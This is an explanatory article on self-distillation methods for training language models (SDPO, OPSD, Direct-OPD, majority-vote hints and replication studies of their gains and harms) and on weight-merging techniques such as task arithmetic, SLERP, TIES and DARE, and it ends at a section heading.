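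They then trained the model on chemistry, tool use and medical questions in turn. With self-distillation, it kept each skill while learning the next, but with ordinary fine-tuning it lost much of the earlier ones. In another test, the model learned about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. Self-distillation reached 89% on direct questions and 98% on questions that used the new facts indirectly, while fine-tuning reached 80% on both. A model that could look up the right article scored 91% and 100%. The new facts came from Wikipedia articles, so the "self" in self-distillation refers only to the weights.

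The difference was starker for a model that already reasons at length. Olmo-3-7B-Think scored 31.2% on the medical questions. Fine-tuning on short expert answers shortened its reasoning and lowered the score to 23.5%, while self-distillation on the same answers raised it to 43.7%. Training took about four times as long with self-distillation as with fine-tuning. The student also picked up stray phrases such as "Based on the text..." from the teacher, which had been given a text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss mostly fixed this.

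Hübotter and colleagues used feedback that programming environments already provide, such as a report that line 73 divided by zero on a certain input. Their method, SDPO, raised Qwen3-8B from 27.9% to 48.8% on 131 recent contest problems, while GRPO reached 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. Error messages and the model's own successful attempts each helped, and using both worked best.

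SDPO can also work when the only feedback is a right-or-wrong score. If the model gets a question wrong in one attempt and right in another, SDPO shows the teacher a correct answer. Across science and tool-use tasks with two models, SDPO averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Most of the lead came from chemistry, where Olmo3-7B-Instruct reached 80.0% with SDPO and at most 57.5% with GRPO. GRPO did better on biology for both models. SDPO's answers were on average less than a third as long as GRPO's, with less backtracking and repetition.

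The same method can help a model solve a single very hard problem. An ordinary reward gives no guidance until the first success, but error messages give some after every failure. On problems that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, training on the feedback from each failed attempt led to solutions in about a third as many attempts as sampling repeatedly or continuing the conversation.

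Zhao and colleagues tested their version, OPSD, on three sizes of Qwen3, using up to 30,000 mathematics problems with worked solutions. These are average scores on three competitions:

| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning | GRPO, best | OPSD, step 100 | OPSD, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1% | 35.8% | 37.7% | 42.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2% | 58.6% | 62.7% | 61.4% | 63.6% |
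| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 59.8% | 64.0% | 63.4% | 64.8% |

The "best" columns take the highest score from several checkpoints, which inflates both methods' scores. At a fixed 100 steps, OPSD gained only 0.2 points on the 4B model and scored below GRPO's best on both larger models. OPSD's clearer advantage is that it generates less text, with one answer of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. A later test by Luo and colleagues also found gains for OPSD in mathematics, but slight losses for SDPO when its teacher received reference solutions.

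### What produces the gain

Shenfeld and colleagues found that training the student on answers written by the informed teacher helped less than training it on its own text. Hübotter and colleagues got a similar result on the programming problems, where fine-tuning on the teacher's correct answers scored 42.7% and SDPO scored 48.8%. A student that copies good answers never practises recovering from its own mistakes, so one early error can lead it into situations its training did not cover.

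Feedback on every token also explains only part of the improvement. When Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's credits into a single number per answer, the results got worse but still beat GRPO's. The extra information in the error messages therefore helps even when each answer gets only one number, as in GRPO.

At least for learning from demonstrations, these gains seem to go beyond sharpening, which only makes the model's existing good answers more frequent. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the advantage held steady up to 128 attempts, whereas an advantage from sharpening alone should shrink as the original model gets more attempts. This makes sense because the demonstrations added information from outside the model.

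Self-distillation generally worked better with larger models. On chemistry questions, it did worse than fine-tuning for a model with 3 billion weights, but beat it by 4 points at 7 billion and by 7 points at 14 billion. SDPO's lead over GRPO also grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B. OPSD showed the opposite pattern, with its largest gain on the smallest model, perhaps because a model needs less skill to use a full worked solution than to use an error message.

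If better models are better teachers, each gain could lead to further gains. Hübotter and colleagues provide some direct evidence, because their teacher improves along with the student. The student eventually outscored the teacher it started with, so the starting teacher's score was not a ceiling. But letting the teacher improve added little. The best score was 48.8% with a frozen teacher and 49.3% or 50.6% with the two kinds of slowly updated teacher, with margins of error of up to 0.9 points. A teacher that always used the student's latest weights reached only 36.1%, and training eventually broke down.

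### The direction of the divergence

Shenfeld and colleagues show that minimising reverse KL is equivalent to reinforcement learning with the reward ln π(y|x, c) − ln π(y|x), where x is the question, y the answer and c the demonstration. This rewards the model for answers that the demonstration makes more likely. In practice, though, they found that forward KL, which weights tokens by the teacher's probability, worked better. Zhao and colleagues found the same on the 2025 AIME, where 50 steps with forward KL raised Qwen3-1.7B from 36.7% to 43.9% but reverse KL reached only 37.5%.

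A likely reason is that reverse KL gives little weight to tokens the student is very unlikely to generate. Suppose the student gives a useful token a probability of 0.001, the informed teacher gives it 0.5, and a single other token has the remaining probability in both cases. Forward KL then pushes the useful token's score up about 70 times as hard as reverse KL does. In the earlier example of 0.7 and 0.3, the two push almost equally hard. The choice between them therefore matters most when the privileged information favors tokens the student would rarely generate.

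With forward KL, Zhao and colleagues found that stylistic words, such as the connectives between reasoning steps, often had larger divergences than mathematical ones. Without a cap on how much these words contributed to the loss, the student's accuracy fell during training.

### Using a majority vote as the hint

All three founding methods need some outside information, even if it is only a right-or-wrong score. *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with the model's own majority vote. The model answers each problem eight times. If at least half of the attempts agree, the longest agreeing attempt becomes the teacher's hint, and the student trains on the attempts that disagreed. The method skips a problem if fewer than half of the attempts agree or if all of them do.

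These are average scores on five mathematics tests, without the model's long reasoning mode:

| Training method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0% | 43.6% |
| Vote used as a reward | 41.8% | 43.5% |
| Vote used as a hint | 49.5% | 54.3% |
| Correct solution used as a hint (OPSD) | 46.3% | 52.0% |

The second and third rows use the same kind of vote and the same number of generated answers, so the token-level feedback seems to account for most of the difference between their results in a short run. With long reasoning switched on, the models started at about 75% and gained only around two points.

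Surprisingly, the vote did better than a correct solution, but its lead may not hold up. Li and colleagues picked the best checkpoint in each case and have not yet repeated the runs with different random seeds. In their follow-up tests, a similar setting scored 57.1% instead of 54.3%, a difference larger than the lead. One possible advantage of the vote is that the hint is in the model's own style.

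The hint has to include the working. When the teacher received only the majority's final answer, the 8B model scored lower than it had before training. Raising the agreement threshold also made the results worse. With eight attempts, a 90% threshold requires all of them to agree, which leaves no disagreeing attempts to train on, and the score stayed close to the untrained model's.

In a sample of 64 problems, about 13% of the answers that won the majority vote were wrong. When the winning answer is wrong, training steers the student towards the error, as in other uses of majority voting. Li and colleagues tested the method only on competition mathematics, where a program can easily tell whether two answers agree.

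### Improving a stronger model with a weaker one

On-policy distillation from a weaker teacher normally makes a student worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B model that scored 56.7% on the 2024 AIME to imitate a 1.5B teacher that scored 51.3% after reinforcement learning. The 7B model's score fell to about 50%.

Their alternative, Direct-OPD, transfers only what reinforcement learning changed in the small model. It credits each token with the logarithm of the ratio between the small model's probabilities after and before that training. Suppose the small model gave the right next token a probability of 0.3 before training and 0.6 afterwards, and the large model already gives it 0.8. Imitation would pull the large model down to 0.6. Direct-OPD instead applies the small model's changes to the large model. It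 doubles the weight on the right token and multiplies the weight on the alternatives by 0.4/0.7, because their total probability in the small model fell from 0.7 to 0.4. After rescaling, the large model's probability for the right token rises to 0.93.

The justification comes from inverting the sharpening formula. If training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), then the log of the ratio of the probabilities after and before training gives the reward r, up to a scale and a constant for each question. The two small checkpoints together therefore work as a reward model, and the large model needs no answer key. Another loss term keeps the large model close to its original state.

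With this method, the 7B model rose from 56.7% to 63.1%, and Qwen3-4B, which was already far ahead of the teacher, rose from 72.5% to 77.6%. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 48.3% to 58.3% in about four hours on eight GPUs. Separately, Feng and colleagues trained the small and the large model for the same number of reinforcement learning steps, which took about 160 hours for the small model and about 320 for the large one. Transferring the small model's gain to the large model generally gave better results than training the large model directly. They also transferred gains from two pairs of small models to one student, one after the other, and report that the improvements added up.

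The method reduces the compute needed to upgrade a line of models, because a company could run the compute-intensive search on a small model and reuse the result on larger ones. The original gain still has to come from reinforcement learning with a reliable verifier. The signal also becomes less reliable when the large model writes text that neither small checkpoint would be likely to produce. In one test, training on the first 2,000 tokens of each answer gave an average score of 48.8%, while training on 6,000 tokens gave 45.6%, probably because the small models' signal gets worse further into a stronger model's reasoning.

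## When self-distillation helps and when it harms

Many more papers followed the first ones on self-distillation. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (Robert and Qader, 2026) puts the number of works in the field at more than two hundred by August 2026. Several research groups have since repeated the original experiments with stricter controls, under which much of the reported gain disappeared.

### Tests on unfamiliar problems

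Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) carried out the closest replication in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* They re-ran SDPO, in which the teacher sees error messages or a correct attempt, and OPSD, in which it sees a worked solution. They found that self-distillation mostly does not improve reasoning, and that the gains they could reproduce came from overfitting or from reasoning habits the model already had.

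SDPO's best-known result, its lead over the reinforcement learning baseline GRPO, came from 131 programming problems that the model had also trained on, with half of each problem's test cases removed during training. Adhinarta and colleagues instead trained on half of the problems and tested on the other half. After 200 steps, GRPO had raised scores on the new problems by 3.7 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.9 for Qwen3-14B and 2.6 for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, while SDPO had lowered them by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points.

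On the practised problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score by 23.1 points on the test cases used in training and by 18.4 on hidden ones, so the model had learned to solve those particular problems and not just to fit their tests. For both Qwen models, GRPO overtook SDPO even on practised problems after about 160 steps, whereas the original comparison had stopped at about 80.

The science and tool-use results held up better, at least within the subject the model trained on. Qwen3-8B's average score across five subjects rose from 49.6% to 66.1% with SDPO and to 67.0% with GRPO. SDPO was clearly ahead of GRPO in chemistry and clearly behind it in tool use. But training on any one science with SDPO lowered the average score in the other four subjects by 7.1 to 16.6 points, while training with GRPO raised it slightly.

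### What the hidden solution contributes

Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering, which is called thinking mode, or answer directly. In Zhao and colleagues' OPSD experiments, the student practised answering directly while the teacher was in thinking mode. The teacher therefore had two advantages, the solution and the mode. Adhinarta and colleagues separated them by switching the teacher's mode and by showing it the right solution, no solution, or the solution to a different problem. These are Qwen3-8B's average scores on three mathematics competitions:

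| Teacher's mode | Solution shown to the teacher | Student tested in thinking mode | Student tested answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 63.1% | 19.3% |
| Thinking | Correct | 65.0% | 33.1% |
| Thinking | None | 65.3% | 44.6% |
| Thinking | From another problem | 65.1% | 33.2% |
| Direct | Correct | 64.6% | 19.5% |
| Direct | None | 64.5% | 20.4% |
| Direct | From another problem | 64.9% | 19.1% |

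The correct solution never gave the best result. The large gains in the last column appeared only with a thinking teacher, because the student had learned to reason at length even when told to answer directly. In some runs, more than two thirds of its direct answers contained a stray end-of-thinking marker.

Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?*, reached a similar conclusion with a different design. They showed the teacher a worked solution to another problem and told it not to treat the solution as a hint. With teacher and student answering directly, Qwen3-8B's average rose from 20.4% to 31.1% when the teacher saw the correct solution and to 41.4% when it saw the unrelated one. A worked example seems to change how the teacher writes, and the student learns from that change. The type of example matters, since physics problems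 lowered accuracy and made many answers repeat endlessly.

The two studies' results differ on one point. When both teacher and student answered directly, Ichihara and colleagues still found a sizeable gain for Qwen3-8B, but Adhinarta and colleagues found almost none. Differences in the teacher's prompt may explain this difference, because small changes to the prompt can have large effects.

Both studies concern mathematics that the model could already partly do, so they don't show that privileged information is useless in general. Shenfeld and colleagues' model, for instance, could not have learned about recent natural disasters from unrelated articles.

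### Predicting the gain before training

Trying out every kind of hint is expensive, so a way to predict which will work would be valuable. He, Sieber and Saponati (2026), in *A Predictive Law for On-Policy Self-Distillation From World Feedback*, propose a simple one. Before training, measure how much better the model scores with the hint than without it. The student's eventual improvement is then roughly a straight-line function of this gap:

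improvement = a + b × gap

For Qwen3-8B, the intercept a was −0.003 and the slope b was 1.492, so a gap of 10 points predicts an improvement of 14.6 points. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, b was 0.663, and the same gap predicts 7.0 points. The slope therefore has to be measured separately for each model family. With one type of hint, a single line fitted four Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion weights.

The law explains 95% of the variation for Qwen3-8B and over 99% for Olmo, but the fit rests on few data points. He and colleagues compared six kinds of hint for Qwen3-8B and, judging by the reported significance level, only three for Olmo. All the runs lasted 50 steps and used LiveCodeBench, where SDPO's gains failed to carry over to new problems. The law may therefore predict how well a model learns the problems it practises on, rather than how well it solves new ones.

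The gap can also mislead for a theoretical reason. *PAST* (2026) gives an example in which the student learns nothing from a perfect teacher. The task is to write ten binary digits that are all the same, and the student picks each digit at random, so it succeeds about 0.2% of the time. The teacher sees the student's finished attempt and repeats its last digit in every position, so it always succeeds. But that last digit is still random when the student picks each digit. Over many attempts, the teacher recommends 0 and 1 equally often at each position, which is what the student already does.

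*Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tested 16 kinds of hint on agent tasks and found the same weakness in practice. How much a hint helped the teacher did not reliably predict how much the student learned. A better predictor was whether the teacher disagreed with the student mainly at the steps where the student went wrong.

### A teacher that has no reason to doubt

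In mathematics, the gap can be enormous and training can still do harm. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, gave a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 100 problems that it found hard. They counted ten words that express doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check":

| What the model saw | Correct | Average length in tokens | Doubt words per answer |
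|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| An earlier answer written with the solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

A model that is given the answer has little need to check its work or try another approach. A student without the answer still needs to do both, but self-distillation trains it to write as if it had the answer. To test whether this matters, Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers written without help, and separately on 800 correct answers written with the solution in view. Training on the first set lowered the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 54.8% to 51.0%, while training on the second set instead lowered it to 20.2%.

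Self-distillation caused the same kind of damage in on-policy training. SDPO with full solutions cut the model's AIME score by about 40%, while GRPO raised it slightly, from 54.7% to 56.0%. When Kim and colleagues added a penalty on the ten doubt words to GRPO, the answers got shorter and the scores fell, though less than with SDPO. Losing these words therefore seems to cause at least part of the harm.

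Self-distillation is riskiest for models that already reason at length. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) applied OPSD to five such models, and all five got worse at competition mathematics. The losses ranged from 0.8 points for OLMo-7B-Think to 6.4 for Qwen3-1.7B, which fell from 37.2% to 30.8%. The trained models matched or beat the originals when limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but mostly did worse when allowed more than 32,000. They had become more concise and no longer got the usual benefit from thinking longer.

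One control shows that the hint is a cause of the harm. When Qwen3-1.7B learned from the larger Qwen3-8B without any solutions, its score rose to 39.2%. When the same teacher was also given the solutions as a hint, the student's score fell to 35.0%. Kaur and colleagues also looked at points where reasoning could go several ways, which they defined as positions where the teacher gives every token a probability below 25%. These made up about 8.3% of positions for a teacher without a hint and 3.5% for one with a full solution.

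Researchers have proposed several repairs for this problem:

- **Turning thinking mode off during training.** In Kaur and colleagues' test, this kept Qwen3-4B at 59.0%, compared with 59.1% before training and 53.2% after training with thinking on. *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) reports a similar pattern. This avoids the harm but adds almost nothing to the model's performance in thinking mode.
- **Showing the teacher less.** Giving it only the final answer did less damage in Kaur and colleagues' experiments, but also brought smaller gains on short answers. Luo and colleagues use several teachers that see different parts of the solution. At each token, the teachers vote on whether to support the student's choice, and the student learns from the member of the majority that differs most from it. This raised average scores by up to 5.9 points over the starting model.
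- **Changing the teacher's internal state.** Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steering the Teacher*, adjust the teacher's internal activations to make it more willing to reconsider and less likely to refer to the solution. The student then reconsidered about as often as the original model, and was more accurate than with ordinary OPSD.

### Token scores biased by the hint

Self-distillation assumes that the informed teacher favours tokens that lead to right answers. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) tested this on the 2025 AIME and found that the teacher's scores were close to chance at telling correct attempts from incorrect ones. Every version of training that used these scores did worse than GRPO. On biology questions, the scores separated correct answers from incorrect ones much better, and SDPO training succeeded.

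A few tokens can also dominate the training signal. In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), 3% of tokens accounted for about half of the total difference between teacher and student. Some students even began to mention "the given solution", though only the teacher had been given one.

Adhinarta and colleagues measured the bias more directly. They compared the direction in which each training method pushes the model's weights with the direction that would raise rewards on new problems. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. For Qwen3-8B in mathematics, the similarity was +0.12 for GRPO and between −0.16 and −0.17 for the six versions of OPSD. Self-distillation's updates varied far less between runs than GRPO's, as intended, but they pushed the weights away from the direction that would raise rewards.

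This is weaker evidence than the test scores because it describes only a very small first step from the starting model. OPSD with a thinking teacher also had a negative similarity but greatly improved the student's direct answers.

The natural solution is to combine the teacher's detailed feedback with a reward from a reliable verifier, and *VASPO* (2026) describes the two as complementary. Adhinarta and colleagues cite two methods that keep GRPO and use the informed teacher only to adjust how much credit each token receives. In the agent experiments with 16 kinds of hint, adding good hints to GRPO sped up early learning and could improve the final result. But fixed hints became redundant as the student improved, and on small datasets they could encourage overfitting.

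### Errors that build up over long training

Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether self-distillation preserves old skills by comparing it with ordinary fine-tuning. In *Denser ≠ Better*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead compared SDPO with GRPO, training a model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. SDPO learned faster at first, raising the mathematics score from 32.7% to 56.4%, while GRPO raised it to 44.7%. But after all four stages, SDPO's mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, compared with 48.9% before any training. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

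Training on a single subject did less uniform damage. For example, training on science with SDPO raised the mathematics score from 32.7% to 55.6%. The worst losses came on tasks moderately similar to the training material, perhaps because they were close enough for training to affect them but too different to benefit.

The results of self-distillation depend heavily on how the teacher is updated. A frozen teacher slowly falls behind the student, while one that follows the student closely can copy its mistakes and reinforce them. When the teacher's weights moved 5% of the way towards the student's at every step, SDPO reached only 34.4% in mathematics, even without training on later subjects. Making an equivalent update once every ten steps gave 55.0%. Replacing the teacher completely every ten steps gave 57.5%, slightly better than never updating it.

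Wang, Zhao and colleagues also tried undoing part of the training afterwards, keeping half of the change in the weights and only its strongest components. This raised the model's score on logic puzzles from 74.5% to 79.4% but lowered its mathematics score from 56.4% to 50.2%. Repeated rounds have another problem. The student and teacher share weights, so training the student can also change how the model answers when given a hint, and make it a worse teacher in the next round. To prevent this, *ReSAIL* (2026) adds a loss that keeps the model's hinted answers close to those of the current teacher.

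### Meta's alternative

In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Meta and the University of California, Riverside take the opposite view of moving teachers and replace the teacher with the latest student after every update. They also place the solution in the teacher's context as if the model had written it. The student then tends to check its work too much, so the model also tries to shorten each answer without seeing the solution, and trains on the rewrite if it is shorter and correct.

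These are average scores on four mathematics competitions. The first three columns of scores are for models answering directly:

| Model | Before training | OPSD | Meta's method | Before training, in thinking mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.2% | 10.4% | 26.9% | 36.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.6% | 22.9% | 61.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.5% | 30.4% | 66.0% | 62.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 56.2% | 51.0% | 63.6% | Not reported |

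Qwen3-8B's answers became more than four times as long, but its score rose to only 3.9 points above the untrained model's score in thinking mode (last column). Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from restoring the long reasoning that direct answering had switched off. However, the OPSD model scored only 30.8% when forced to write 16,384 tokens, so length alone was not enough.

Updating the teacher as the student trained was essential. Without the rewrites, Qwen3-8B reached 65.8% with an updated teacher and 48.0% with a frozen one. Kim and colleagues, however, found that even a slowly updated teacher made the damage worse. A plausible explanation is that updating the teacher amplifies whichever habit the student is acquiring. That habit was confidence in Kim and colleagues' experiments and doubt in Meta's, where the teacher's probability of stopping after a wrong answer fell from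 90% to 41%. This is a feedback loop in which a better student makes a better teacher, but the 8B model's accuracy stopped rising within 100 to 150 steps.

### Tasks, model sizes and training lengths

Self-distillation works best on narrow tasks where the test resembles the training. The chemistry dataset on which SDPO did well has 2,400 questions but only six main types of question. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of variety by training Qwen3-8B on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128, SDPO quickly reached high scores on the training problems and made answers up to eight times shorter. With 512, the shorter answers began to lower even the training score. On problems outside the training set, SDPO did worse than the original model at every size, and the smallest training sets did the most harm.

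Larger models do not reliably avoid the problem. Hübotter and colleagues found that SDPO's lead over GRPO grew with model size, but Adhinarta and colleagues found no gain on new programming problems even at 14 billion weights. Their mathematics results showed no clear trend with size. In thinking mode, the best version of OPSD added 7.4 points at 1.7 billion weights, 0.8 at 4 billion, 2.2 at 8 billion and 1.1 at 14 billion. Neither study covers the much larger models that AI companies release.

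Most of the reported advantages come from runs of 50 to 100 steps, when models are still learning faster from self-distillation than from reinforcement learning. Self-distillation also saves less computing than one would expect from the number of tokens generated. Robert and Qader cite a measurement in which one OPSD step took 20.6 seconds and one GRPO step took 11.2 on the same hardware. They also warn against reading much into small gains. An AIME exam has only 30 questions, so one more right answer adds over three points, and scores can differ by up to fifteen points between random seeds.

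## How merging the weights of several models works

Distillation passes a skill from one model to another through text and probabilities, while model merging combines the weights directly. A developer takes several networks of the same design and computes each weight of a new network from the matching weights of the old ones. The new network needs no more compute to run than any one of the originals. It is not obvious that it should work, since averaging two computer programs line by line would produce nonsense.

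### Why averaging two networks can work

The training loss is like the height of a landscape in which every weight is a horizontal direction. Training moves a model downhill, so a well-trained model sits somewhere low. The average of two models is the midpoint of the straight line between them, and it works well only if the ground there is also low. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, measure the ridge along the line as a loss barrier:

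ΔL = max L((1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂) − max(L(θ₁), L(θ₂))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of the two models, L is the loss, and the first maximum is taken over every mixing share α from 0 to 1.

Models fine-tuned from the same base model usually have a low barrier between them, because fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly and leaves them in the same low-loss region. According to a bound from Song and Zheng, the loss of the averaged model exceeds the mean of the two original losses by at most (K/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where K limits how sharply the loss landscape can curve and ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ is the distance between the models' weights. Halving that distance therefore cuts the maximum increase in loss to a quarter.

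Networks that start from different random weights are also harder to merge because the order of the units within a layer is arbitrary. Suppose one small network has a unit that responds to cats followed by one that responds to dogs, and another network has the same two units in the opposite order. Both networks work equally well, but averaging their weights produces two units that each respond partly to cats and partly to dogs. Ten units can appear in 3,628,800 different orders, and real layers have thousands of units.

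Researchers can try to reorder one network's units to match the other's before averaging. In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) describe such methods as complex and less robust, and say they usually need extra training. Networks that start from a shared base don't need this reordering, because each unit keeps roughly the role it had after pretraining.

### Averages, task vectors and spherical interpolation

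The simplest merge of N models is the uniform average:

θ = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_N) / N

A weighted average gives each model its own share, θ = α₁θ₁ + … + α_Nθ_N, with shares that add up to 1.

Most other methods work with task vectors. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base, τᵢ = θᵢ − θ_base. Task arithmetic adds up these differences and applies them to the base with a chosen strength λ:

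θ = θ_base + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τ_N)

Setting λ to 1/N gives the uniform average again. Developers usually try several values and keep the one that scores best on validation problems.

Averaging tends to shrink the changes that fine-tuning made. Ramé and colleagues found that the task vectors of separately trained copies were nearly at right angles to each other. The average of two equally long vectors at right angles is only 71% as long as either one, so the merged model ends up closer to the base than its ingredients were. Spherical linear interpolation, or SLERP, corrects for this by following an arc instead of a straight line:

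θ = θ_base + [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] · τ₁ + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] · τ₂

Here Ω is the angle between the two task vectors, and λ is now the share of the second model. In Ramé and colleagues' experiments, SLERP consistently produced higher rewards than straight averaging, but it also moved the model slightly further from its original behaviour.

### TIES and DARE, with an example of three weights

All these formulas combine every change, including those that contradict each other. Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, proposed a method that removes some of the conflicts first:

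1. **Trim.** In each task vector, keep only the largest changes, by default the top 20%, and set the rest to zero.
2. **Elect a sign.** For each weight, add up the remaining changes from all the models. The sign of the total decides whether the weight will go up or down.
3. **Merge.** Average only the changes that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros. Multiply the result by λ and add it to the base.

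Suppose fine-tuning changed three weights of model A by (+0.4, −0.2, 0) and the same weights of model B by (−0.1, −0.3, +0.6). Because there are so few weights, trimming keeps the two largest changes in each model, and λ is 1 for TIES. SLERP uses equal shares of the two models. The last column gives the length of each vector of changes.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
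| Model A | +0.40 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Model B | −0.10 | −0.30 | +0.60 | 0.68 |
| Plain average | +0.15 | −0.25 | +0.30 | 0.42 |
| SLERP | +0.21 | −0.34 | +0.41 | 0.57 |
| TIES | +0.40 | −0.25 | +0.60 | 0.76 |

A and B conflict on weight 1, which rose by 0.4 in A and fell by 0.1 in B. In the plain average, B's small change cancels part of A's large one and leaves only +0.15. TIES trims B's change and keeps A's full +0.4. Even without trimming, the sign election would have excluded B's change because A's is larger. For weight 3, which A never changed, the plain average counts A's zero and halves B's change, while TIES ignores the zero and keeps B's change in full.

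The drawback for model B is that the first weight is now 0.5 away from the value B's own training gave it, compared with 0.25 under the plain average. TIES therefore relies on small changes being unimportant. Yadav, Tam and colleagues found good evidence that they are. Models that kept only the largest 20% of their changes performed about as well as before. Reversing the signs of the largest changes ruined performance, while reversing the signs of the smallest 70% or 80% made little difference.

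DARE removes changes at random instead of by size. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (Yadav, Vu and colleagues, 2024) gives the rule as τ̂ = (1 − M)τ / (1 − p), where M is 1 for a dropped change and 0 for a kept one, and p is the chance of dropping each change. If p is 0.8, a surviving change of +0.1 becomes +0.5, which keeps the expected change the same. Two models would then both keep their change to the same weight only 4% of the time, so they rarely conflict. Either task arithmetic or TIES can then merge the surviving changes.

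### Searching for a good recipe

Every method has settings to choose, such as how much of each model to use and how much to trim, and the best values can differ between layers. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), a team trained three specialists from one checkpoint by reinforcement learning and merged them with SLERP in two stages. They set separate shares for different groups of weights within each layer and found the values by grid search, trying every combination from a list. They have no general rule for applying these settings to another model.

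Grid search soon becomes impractical, because ten settings with five options each give almost ten million combinations. Akiba and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI used evolutionary search instead. The program starts with a batch of random recipes, builds a merged model from each and scores it on a set of problems. It keeps the best recipes, combines and slightly alters them to make a new batch, and repeats. A recipe can set each model's share in every layer, or choose which layers to take from which model. In their best-known example, they combined a Japanese language model with English-language mathematics models, and the merged model could solve mathematics problems in Japanese.

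Each candidate needs only some arithmetic and a test, so the search takes much less compute than training every candidate. The search is a form of the general self-improvement loop, with the test problems as the verifier, and it can overfit to them if there are few. *SimMerge* (2026) uses measures of similarity between the models to choose the merging rule, which is meant to reduce the need for search.

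### Merging copies trained on the same task

Developers often fine-tune a model several times with different settings, keep the best copy and discard the others. In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues proposed averaging the copies' weights instead, and called the result a "model soup". They found that this could improve accuracy without making the model slower. Each training run leaves its copy with some quirks, and averaging partly cancels them.

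A plain average is not always enough, even when all the copies learned the same task. Yadav, Tam and colleagues merged ten versions of BERT, an early language model, that they had downloaded from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They did this separately for two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and recognising paraphrases:

| Method | Sentence follows | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
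| Plain average | 59.9% | 78.2% |
| Running all ten models and combining their predictions | 70.8% | 86.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 71.8% | 86.0% |
| TIES | 72.2% | 86.8% |

The TIES-merged model slightly outperformed the ten models working together and took a tenth of the compute to run. On a third, similar task, it did slightly worse than task arithmetic.

Checkpoints from a single training run can also be merged, but they are more alike and offer less to combine. *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging* (2025) set each checkpoint's share of the merge based on its training loss. In preference training, the best merge improved on the final checkpoint by about 1%.

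### Conflicting skills

Merging is harder when the models learned different tasks. Yadav, Tam and colleagues fine-tuned separate copies of T5-Large, a Google language model, on seven language tasks. These models averaged 88.8% on their own tasks, and a single model trained on all seven reached 88.1%. The best merge, made with TIES, reached 76.9%, while a plain average of the weights reached only 59.6%. With two tasks, TIES and task arithmetic lost almost nothing, but every method got worse as the researchers added tasks and more weights had conflicting signs.

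Most of this loss seems to come from choosing the wrong signs. In an experiment with eleven tasks and a small set of trainable weights, TIES scored 66.4%. When the researchers copied the signs from a model trained on all eleven tasks, the merged model scored 72.0%, close to the 73.1% that the jointly trained model scored. But a developer who already has a jointly trained model has little reason to merge the specialists.

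Merging causes fewer conflicts when the models are larger and when their base model was already trained to follow instructions. Yadav, Vu and colleagues merged between two and eight specialists made from Google's PaLM-2, in sizes from 1 to 64 billion weights. They scored each merged model relative to the specialists, with 1 meaning that it matched each specialist on that specialist's own task. For models with 8 billion weights, going from two to eight specialists lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.39. When the base model was instruction-tuned, the score fell only from 0.91 to 0.86. With 64 billion weights and an instruction-tuned base, plain averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE all performed about equally well, so the merging method mattered much less than the base model.

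Training a specialist for longer can make it worse for merging. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging*, explain this as a trade-off. More training helps each specialist fit its own data but also increases the part of the merged model's error that comes from poor generalisation, so the merged model's accuracy first rises and then falls. They tested this on thousands of image classifiers but not on language models. A merge may also lose behaviour that nobody tested, such as a model's refusal to help with dangerous requests.

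### How many models are worth merging

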